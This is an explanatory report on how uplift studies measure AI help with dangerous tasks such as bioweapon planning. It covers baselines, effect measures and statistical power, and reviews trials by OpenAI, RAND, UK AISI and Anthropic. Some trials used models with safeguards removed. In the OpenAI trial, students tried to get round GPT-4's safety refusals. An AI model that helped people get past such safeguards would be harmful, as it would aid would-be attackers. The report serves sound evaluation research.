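# Why measured AI uplift in dangerous capabilities depends on what the people tested already have

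## What an uplift study measures and what its baseline is

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work and customer service. A smaller number cover tasks that could contribute to an attack, such as planning the production of a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

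Uplift is the improvement that access to an AI system causes in a person's performance, measured against a stated alternative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some other meanings of the term. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute uses it for help to people who mean harm, and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means the change in a model's own scores from one version to the next. The word also implies improvement, although some uplift studies find that AI did not help.

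Developers run these studies partly because many of the leading companies have committed to test their models regularly for dangerous capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Insufficient evidence can lead to too much caution as easily as too little. The EU AI Act now also requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). After a RAND trial of AI help with cyberattacks, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommended that regulators make developers report uplift specifically.

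AI developers' promises are often about what people can do with a model. OpenAI, for example, has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what those novices could have done without the models, and nobody can find that out by reading a model's answers.

### How a trial works

Uplift studies take their design from medicine, and a harmless medical example has all the parts. For *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly split 68 students at a German university into two groups of 34. Every student read the same three written cases and named the most likely disease. The control group could consult books and websites but no language model, and a coordinator checked that they complied.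 The AI group could use the same sources plus GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two rheumatologists marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The AI group got 77.5% of its diagnoses right and the control group 32.4%. That is a difference of 45 percentage points, or a risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's) of about 2.4. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the gap to the AI, because it spreads talent and diligence across both groups. But the AI group tried each case unaided first and then again with the model, so some of its gain may come from the second attempt.

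Measured uplift also depends on how performance is scored. In a pilot on office-type tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that participants with AI earned 25% more points on average but did not finish significantly faster. Measuring only completion time would have shown no clear uplift.

Early work on biological risk lacked control groups. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported a one-hour classroom exercise at MIT in which three small groups of non-scientists asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers judged the answers alarming, but because all three groups had chatbots, the exercise could not show how far the same people would have got with a search engine alone.

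### Three things called "the baseline"

The "baseline" of an uplift study can mean three things. It can mean the **starting resources**, which are the skill, facilities, materials, money and time that both groups have before anyone adds AI. It can mean the **comparison condition**, which is what the control group is allowed to use instead of the AI under test. It can also mean the **starting success rate**, which is the share of the control group that succeeds.

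Researchers use "baseline" in different senses. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people experienced in running uplift studies, use "control condition" for the comparison group within a study and "baseline" for a reference point used across studies. They note that other authors use "baseline" for measurements taken before the experiment starts. McCaslin and colleagues use "human baseline" for people's scores that are compared with a model's.

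A baking example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 200 home cooks try to make croissants, half with a chatbot and half without one as controls. Everyone has a full kitchen and can look up recipes online, and a judge passes or fails each batch without knowing who baked it. In this trial, 40 of the 100 controls and 60 of the 100 cooks with the chatbot pass. The table starts with that result and then changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are invented.

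| The trial | Controls who pass (of 100) | AI group who pass (of 100) | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cooks, full kitchen, online recipes | 40 | 60 | +20 | 1.5 |
| Same, but nobody has an oven | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Same, but professional pastry cooks | 95 | 96 | +1 | 1.01 |
| Same, but the controls have no recipes | 10 | 60 | +50 | 6 |
| Same, but everyone bakes scones | 90 | 95 | +5 | 1.06 |

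The chatbot is the same in every row. Removing the oven or testing professionals changes the starting resources, and uplift nearly disappears in both cases. Home cooks can't use good advice without an oven, and professionals hardly need it. Taking recipes away from the control group changes the comparison condition and more than doubles the difference between the groups, though the AI group bakes no better than before.

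A designer chooses the resources and the comparison, but learns the starting success rate, the share of controls who succeed, only by running the study. That rate also depends on how hard the task is and where the judge sets the pass mark, which is why the effect is smaller for scones than for croissants, even with the same cooks in the same kitchens.

In the trial by Roemer and colleagues, the effect of AI differed between two cases, although the students, model and permitted sources were the same for both. On a rare disease of the blood vessels, none of the control group found the right diagnosis, while 85.3% of the AI group did. On rheumatoid arthritis, the control group scored 55.9% and the AI group 52.9%, because the model often proposed a juvenile form of arthritis and many students accepted that diagnosis.

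A control group with no successes also causes a problem for ratios, because calculating one means dividing by zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing performance with AI by performance without it, and accepts that the result is infinite when performance without AI is zero. It treats an infinite result as a warning that AI has made someone capable of a thing they could not do before. That is reasonable if the task was impossible without AI, but in a small group, a zero may only mean that success was rare.

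### What the designer decides

Even within one study, the label "novice" can cover people with rather different levels of skill. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a range of allowed skill for each type of weapon they studied (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Participants in the biology part needed to have completed at least one college-level course in the life sciences but could not have finished a degree in the field. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement.

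Participants' skill with AI can also affect the measured uplift. For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic split eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude, Anthropic's model, took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. The participants used Claude every day, and Anthropic expected a smaller gap among people less familiar with AI, because those with it would need time to learn it and those without it would not be losing a tool they were used to.

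The baseline also depends on which tools the control group may use. Some researchers limit their controls to basic internet search, while others allow human experts or alternative software, according to Paskov and colleagues. These limits are harder to enforce than those in a drug trial, because participants can open a chatbot on their phones, while patients can seldom get the drug outside the trial. Researchers have to be just as careful in specifying which model the AI group uses, how its users are trained, which other tools it is connected to, and whether its safety filters are on. The model may still change after they choose it. One of the researchers interviewed found that a model had started refusing more requests after an update.

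Facilities, materials, money and time are easier to overlook, because participants are usually all given them and a published summary may not mention them. One interviewee complained of developers' reports: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" In an attack, getting these resources would be an obstacle in itself, so a study that supplies them measures what AI adds for someone who already has them.

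The last choice is whether participants do written or physical tasks. Much of the published work is *in silico*, meaning done on a computer, where people answer questions or draft plans. Studies in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials, are slower and more expensive. The two kinds of study can produce quite different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs often raised novices to expert level or beyond on computer-based tasks in dual-use biology, which can be used for medicine or to cause harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a fully equipped laboratory and found no significant difference between those with and without LLM access in how many completed the main sequence of tasks.

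### Why benchmarks cannot settle the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model completes alone. Unlike a trial with human participants, it is quick, cheap and easy to repeat on each new model. But because it involves no people, it doesn't compare what a person can do with the model to what they could do without it.

The second omission can be large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three models, given the full scenarios directly, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home.

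Some of the models' knowledge seems to have been lost in their conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models' scores on exam-style questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated users in place of the participants were not much better predictors.

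People sometimes do better than the model alone. In the trial by Roemer and colleagues, medical students scored 77.5%, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o working alone. The students had medical training, and the researchers gave them a standard prompt and required them to enter the whole case. The tasks also differed between studies, so comparing the results cannot isolate the effect of skill. Still, a model's solo score can overstate or understate what its users will achieve.

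These were older models, and newer ones need less from their users. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) returned to the robot dog ten months after the original experiment. A newer Claude model did four of the tasks alone in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the original team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Somebody still had to supply the robot and plug in the laptop, and the newer model could not bring the ball back. A test of the model alone matters more when the model can do most of the job, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and the two together.

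### From one population to another

Researchers cannot recruit would-be attackers, the people they most want to know about, so studies rely on stand-ins such as students and professionals, who differ from attackers in their motives and often in their means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating each result for a named population, task, form of AI access, comparison and period, and requiring further evidence for any broader claim.

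But decisions about releasing a model necessarily also concern people with less, or more, skill or equipment than the study's participants. It isn't obvious in advance whether applying the study's result to them would overestimate or underestimate their uplift. Someone with less skill than the participants has more to gain from good advice, but may also be less able to follow it. Someone without the laboratory may gain nothing unless the AI can also help them get one.

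## How starting ability changes the size of the measured effect

How much more a less skilled person gains from AI depends partly on how researchers express the gain. Let p₀ be the share of the control group that succeeds at a task and p₁ the share of the AI group. Studies usually report one of these measures:

- percentage-point difference = 100 × (p₁ − p₀)
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

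The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio only when success is rare, though the two are easily confused. Suppose 30% of controls succeed and a study reports an odds ratio of 4.7. The controls' odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of about 2, or a success rate of about 67%. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the controls', is only 2.2. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but the confidence interval beside that figure is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with LLMs, or roughly three and a half times as high.

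The measures can also disagree about who gained most, as these invented results show.

| Group | Controls who succeed | AI group who succeed | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 8% | +6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Trained people | 30% | 67% | +37 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Experts | 90% | 98% | +8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

Beginners show the largest gain when it is measured by the risk ratio, trained people when it is measured by the difference in success rates, and experts when it is measured by the odds ratio. The experts' success rate rose from 90% to 98%, a risk ratio of only about 1.09, but their failure rate fell from 10% to 2%.

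It is hard to estimate harm without the difference between success rates with and without AI. If 1,000 people from each group tried the task, AI would add 60 successes among the beginners and 370 among the trained people. A risk ratio of 4 could also describe a rise from one in a million to four in a million. The same problem arises in medicine. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses a blood-pressure treatment that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in patients at both mild and moderate risk. Doctors had to treat 13 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but 167 mild-risk patients. Studies have found that doctors' willingness to treat depends on which kind of number they see.

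Odds ratios also cause a problem when a study mixes people of different ability. Colnet and colleagues give an invented example in which a treatment raises the frequency of an outcome from 20% to 60% in one subgroup and from 0.6% to 3.5% in another. The odds ratio is about 6 in each subgroup but only 3.9 for everyone together. A study that pooled experts and novices could therefore report an odds ratio lower than the true one for either group. The percentage-point difference for everyone together, however, is the average of the subgroup differences, weighted by subgroup size. Someone who knows the difference at each skill level can calculate the result for a population with a different mix of skills, as long as those differences stay the same.

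### Floor and ceiling effects

The cooks without an oven in the baking example show a floor effect, because the task is so hard for them that nobody succeeds with or without AI. The professionals show a ceiling effect, because nearly all of them succeed without AI. A high starting success rate also limits the risk ratio. If 72% of experts succeed unaided, a perfect assistant can multiply their success rate by at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4. For beginners who start at 2%, the limit is 50.

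*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with bacteria. Half had ChatGPT and the internet, and half had the internet alone. Three of the five with ChatGPT and one of the five controls finished at the first attempt. The researchers still thought the task was too easy to reveal uplift, because the controls could do most of it, although staff had helped people who got stuck. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, if necessary made harder by limiting time or supplies.

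That advice can leave a study with too few successes to compare, because almost everyone in the AI group will also fail a task that almost every control fails, unless AI helps a great deal. The study will then have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose that AI doubles the success rate, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, they need about 80 people per group if success rises from 20% to 40%, but more than 1,100 if it rises from 2% to 4%. With only 80 per group in the second case, they would expect one or two successes among the controls and three in the AI group, a gap that chance could easily produce.

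Researchers have to guess the starting success rate before they can choose a sample size, and the guess can be far off. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of controls to complete their main laboratory sequence, but 6.6% did. When so few people succeed, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what an uplift study has the statistical power to show and what it doesn't, especially if the study is small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot. It also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the sample size from 80 people per group to about 130.

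Scoring partial progress can recover some of the lost information. Several researchers interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) favoured measuring sub-tasks for this reason. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing the previous one. They would also give up formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies, because they think people vary too much and samples will stay small. Close observation is a good way to learn where people get stuck and what the AI told them. But a study of ten people cannot show how often AI turns failure into success, which anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know at least roughly.

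### An example with several stages

Dividing a task into stages also helps in working out what a result means for people with other resources. Imagine a project that requires knowledge, hands-on skill and facilities. Suppose that these are independent, meaning that having one does not change the chance of having another. The chance of completing the project is then the three chances multiplied together:

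P(success) = P(knowledge) × P(skill) × P(facilities)

In another invented example, a novice has a 0.2 chance of having the necessary knowledge, a 0.1 chance of having the hands-on skill and a 0.05 chance of obtaining the facilities. AI raises the novice's chance for knowledge to 0.8. An expert starts at 0.9 for knowledge and 0.8 for skill, and AI raises the knowledge figure to 0.95. If a study supplies the facilities, the chance of obtaining them becomes 1 and no longer affects the product.

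| Person and situation | Without AI | With AI | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, facilities supplied | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | +6 | 4 |
| Novice who must find facilities | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1% | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4% | +0.3 | 4 |
| Same novice, if AI also doubles the chance of finding facilities | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1% | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8% | +0.7 | 8 |
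| Expert, facilities supplied | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% | +4 | 1.06 |

As long as AI affects only knowledge, the novice's risk ratio is 4 with or without the facilities, because the 0.05 multiplies both groups' success rates and cancels out. The difference, however, falls from 6 percentage points to 0.3 without the facilities. A study that supplied a laboratory would give the correct ratio for a novice who had none, but it would overstate the percentage-point gain by a factor of 20.

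If AI also doubles the chance of obtaining facilities, the true ratio is 8. A study that supplies the facilities still finds a ratio of 4, because it skips a stage where AI would have helped. That is half the true ratio, but the measured difference is still too large, at 6 percentage points instead of 0.7.

The ratio can also be too high if AI lowers the chance of success at a stage that the study leaves out. While preparing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Suppose such bad advice halved the novice's chance of having the hands-on skill, from 0.1 to 0.05. A written test of knowledge would still give a ratio of 4, but the ratio for the whole project would be 2. Whether the measured ratio is too high or too low therefore depends on which stages AI helps with, and knowing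 whether a study supplied a laboratory isn't enough to tell.

Whether the novice or the expert gains more also depends on their resources. When both are given facilities, the novice gains 6 points and the expert 4. But an expert who already has a laboratory gains over ten times as many points as a novice who has to find one.

Real stages are rarely independent, since people who know a subject have often practised it as well. Suppose 100 people have the facilities they need, 20 of them have the knowledge and 10 have the hands-on skill. If knowledge and skill are unrelated, about two people have both, and an AI that raises the number with the knowledge from 20 to 80 raises the number with both to about eight. If all 10 skilled people already have the knowledge, the same 10 can succeed with or without AI, so there is no uplift. If all 10 lack the knowledge, nobody can succeed without AI, and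 as many as 10 might succeed with it.

It is hard to say which case is most realistic. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) collects estimates of the correlation between cognitive and manual skills in large populations of workers, which range from roughly −0.4 to 0.1. But these categories are very broad, and laboratory training presumably teaches both kinds of skill together.

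Stages can also affect each other. A person with better knowledge may notice a failed step and repeat it, so help with knowledge can raise success at the hands-on stage too. If people must pass one stage before trying the next, as Hong and colleagues required for some tasks, a comparison at the later stage includes only those who passed, not the full groups that the researchers randomised. AI may have helped weaker participants get that far. If they then fail, AI will look less useful at the later stage than it is.

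### Levelling skills or complementing them

Research on ordinary work offers two general hypotheses about who gains most from AI. Weaker users may gain more because AI supplies what they lack, or stronger users may gain more because they can direct it and check its answers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) uses the terms "leveler" and "amplifier" for these two possibilities.

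More of the evidence so far supports levelling. Benzell and Myers list ten studies of generative AI at work, of which seven found that it narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers and three found that it widened it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which 1,174 adults in Argentina were asked to diagnose a business problem from several documents and write a reply to their boss. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83, which shrank the gap between them from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. Chat records showed that the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, which may be why some of the gap remained.

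Weaker users might gain more simply because they have more mistakes to correct. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tested this by comparing users' answers to the same questions with and without AI. Given the same opportunity to gain, users of low, middling and high ability were about equally likely to take it. They were also about equally likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. If g is the chance that AI corrects an answer the user would have got wrong, and h the chance that it spoils one the user would have got right, then:

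p₁ − p₀ = g × (1 − p₀) − h × p₀

Suppose AI corrects half of every user's wrong answers (g = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of their right ones (h = 0.1). A user who gets 20% of answers right alone gains 38 percentage points, while one who gets 80% right gains 2. The gap between them narrows from 60 points to 24, even though AI is equally likely to fix any given mistake for either of them. AI lowers the scores of users who get more than about 83% right alone. In the Argentine trial, scores with AI remained spread out, so the gap did not close merely because everyone reached full marks. It may still have closed because less educated participants had more mistakes to correct.

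The studies in which AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers suggest when the other hypothesis applies. Cruces and colleagues describe a trial of AI business advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya, in which strong performers gained and weak ones lost. *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out that these entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to decide what to act on. In a study of customer-support agents, by contrast, the AI assistant was trained on successful agents' conversations and passed on their methods. Novice and less skilled agents resolved roughly a third more issues per hour, while the most experienced gained little. A review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that a task's ambiguity affected the benefit of AI more than its complexity did. A novice can follow good instructions through a complicated procedure, but may not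 notice when the instructions are wrong.

The time available may also matter. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cites earlier research suggesting that AI narrows skill gaps when time is short and favours experts when time is unlimited. If that holds for dangerous tasks, novices could gain most in a study lasting a few hours, even though experts would gain more over several months.

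Skill with AI is a separate starting ability. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), fluent users refine their requests and question the answers, while novices tend to accept what they get. Fluent users' conversations contain more visible failures because they step in when the AI goes off track. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats this skill as human capital, and finds that light training and guidance narrowed the gap between users without lowering average performance. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A biology novice who is good with chatbots could therefore gain more from AI than a biologist who is not.

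The pattern can also reverse as AI improves. In Benzell and Myers's model, people's output depends on several complementary tasks, and they hand one of them to AI once it does that task better than they can. The novice and expert from the earlier example, with facilities supplied, behave in much the same way. Without AI, they succeed 2% and 72% of the time, a gap of 70 points. An AI that provides the knowledge with probability 0.9 raises the novice to 9% and adds nothing for the expert, so the gap falls to 63 points. An AI that always provides it raises them to 10% and 80%, and the gap returns to 70 points. Once both rely on AI for knowledge, each further improvement helps the expert more because the expert has better hands-on skill. The model assumes that people know when AI is better than they are, which Benzell and Myers admit is not always true.

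A trial that shows AI helping on average may be far too small to distinguish between the hypotheses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that comparing effects between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect. The trial that needed 160 people in all to detect a rise from 20% to 40% would need about 640 to compare subgroups. Across the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people.

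## Novices, students and experts in biology planning and knowledge studies

A trial that gave novices and experts the same tasks and the same AI could show directly which group gains more. The closest example in biology is the trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested 50 experts with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, a model from 2023. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from the AI group.

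GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though a test of total accuracy alone would have found a significant difference. Answers also became more complete, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that part of this gain reflected only longer answers, because chatbots write everything out and people searching the web don't always note down every detail they find.

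The experts seem to have gained over three times as much as the students, but this is weak evidence that AI helps experts more. The two gains differ by 0.63 points, which is less than the experts' gain, and a trial of 100 people is small for comparing subgroups.

The experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version, which could refuse. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round its safety features, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore have come from using a different version. About half the students used language models every day, and their familiarity with AI should have given them an advantage over the experts, but OpenAI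 found no effect of such experience on scores. The students, whose median age was 25, were also better educated than OpenAI had expected, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

The marking may also have favoured experts. Anyone who missed a basic step got no marks for more advanced steps in the same part of the task, because the real procedure would already have failed. An advanced step supplied by GPT-4 could therefore earn marks for an expert who knew the basics but not for a student who had missed a basic step. Even so, on two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts working without it.

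OpenAI contrasted its findings with those of a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In this red-team exercise, 36 participants of mixed backgrounds played the part of attackers and wrote attack plans. They worked in teams of three, for up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was significant.

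With twelve teams split between three conditions, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Graders found serious flaws in the plans whether or not the team had AI, so there may also have been a floor effect. The models' refusals hindered some participants. Each team mixed people of different backgrounds, so the result is weak evidence about novices or experts in particular. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats the finding as out of date because models had improved so much by mid-2025.

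### Novices with newer models

Much of the current evidence on novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. The time limit was an hour and a half for many questions and 13 hours for the longest task. The LLMs available included several models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants working without LLMs could search the internet but had to avoid features such as Google's AI summaries.

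Accuracy rose overall from about 5% to 17%, but the gain varied widely between tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, and scores on one of the programming tasks rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

One long virology task showed no uplift. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, and they think this meant participants had to read rather than search for information. That may have removed most of the benefit AI could provide.

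In most tests, the scores of participants with AI rose over time, while the control group's scores hardly changed. So a study that stopped after half an hour would probably have found less uplift in the same people.

Novices with LLMs beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.2%. Experts did better only in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. The marking was also strict, since participants had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. With four statements, random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts. Most importantly, none of the experts used an LLM, so the comparison doesn't show whether LLMs would have helped them more or less than they helped the novices.

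The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test they scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the score of novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, they scored 60.5% alone and novices using them scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, novices with LLMs scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that test posted online. Most novices tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. When novices with LLMs reported being 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

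These percentages come from many answers but few people. The ten non-scientists gave all the answers to the written questions. Some participants in both groups had previously tested language models or written prompts for them, so they may have been better at using AI than most people who know equally little biology.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a large effect on a more practical task. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Depending on how many people succeeded without AI, that could mean a rise in the success rate from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 82%.

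"Feasible" is also a fairly generous standard, because a protocol can meet it and still leave plenty for a novice to get wrong. The institute graded AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It then had people try some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

Anthropic describes trials of a broader task, in which participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Controls had basic internet resources, and the AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the controls' plans and contained substantially fewer critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to ruin the attempt. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI could plausibly help a non-expert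 attacker. But according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, each group had only 8 to 10 people, all contractors hired through two outside companies. The institute listed no human uplift trials for the six other developers it examined.

### PhD biologists with and without AI

Anthropic's more recent trials mostly involve people with PhDs. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 outside assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risk, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons, so the remaining question is how much the models can do for experts, or in place of them. The reviewers encourage Anthropic to run larger human trials.

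In Anthropic's main trial of this kind, biologists write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to work with. Anthropic publishes the results in the system cards that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, Anthropic compared PhD-level participants who had the model with others who had only the internet. The AI group's mean score was 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's, so the controls averaged about 0.34.

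Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal, so this result fell just short. The time allowed affected the ratio. Both groups had four days, compared with two in the previous trial, of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic attributes the control group's higher scores in the later trial to the extra time. Compared with the earlier controls, who scored about 0.27, the Opus 4.5 group's score would have given a ratio of 2.4, but the comparison would have been unfair because that group also had the extra days.

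In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic later changed the Opus 4.5 group's mean score to 0.61, which would put the ratio nearer 1.8 if the control group's score stayed the same. People using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, but they had three days instead of four. The model, the shorter time or the particular people in the group could each explain the lower score, and a trial with about ten people per group is too small to separate these explanations.

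To test Claude Mythos Preview, the next model in the series, Anthropic recruited PhD-level biologists without experience of biological weapons or defence against them. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Each had 16 working hours over three days. Graders marked the participants' protocols out of 96 and checked them for 18 possible critical failures.

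Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. None was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had regarded an average below 4.5 as an important signal. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The Mythos Preview average was below the old threshold but above the new one.

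Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols alone, as an agent with access to more tools. These had 4.0 critical failures on average, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols. All five scored at or above the middle of the range for people using the model. There is no sign here that working with a PhD biologist improved the model's protocols, though five attempts are too few to rule it out.

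Anthropic got a similar result in a more open-ended study. It split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with Claude and an internet-only group, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to devise new biological methods. The Claude group scored about twice as high, but expert graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Results did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

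A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5 compared specialists with people from neighbouring fields. Anthropic formed six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and asked them to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

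Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. That may be true, but all six teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far apart they would have been without it. Six teams is also a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Nobody did the work without AI, so the estimate of time saved also depends on the graders' judgement.

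### Whether novices or experts gain more

These results cannot be ranked by size, because the trials differ in so much besides the participants' skill.

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | AI used | Result against the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
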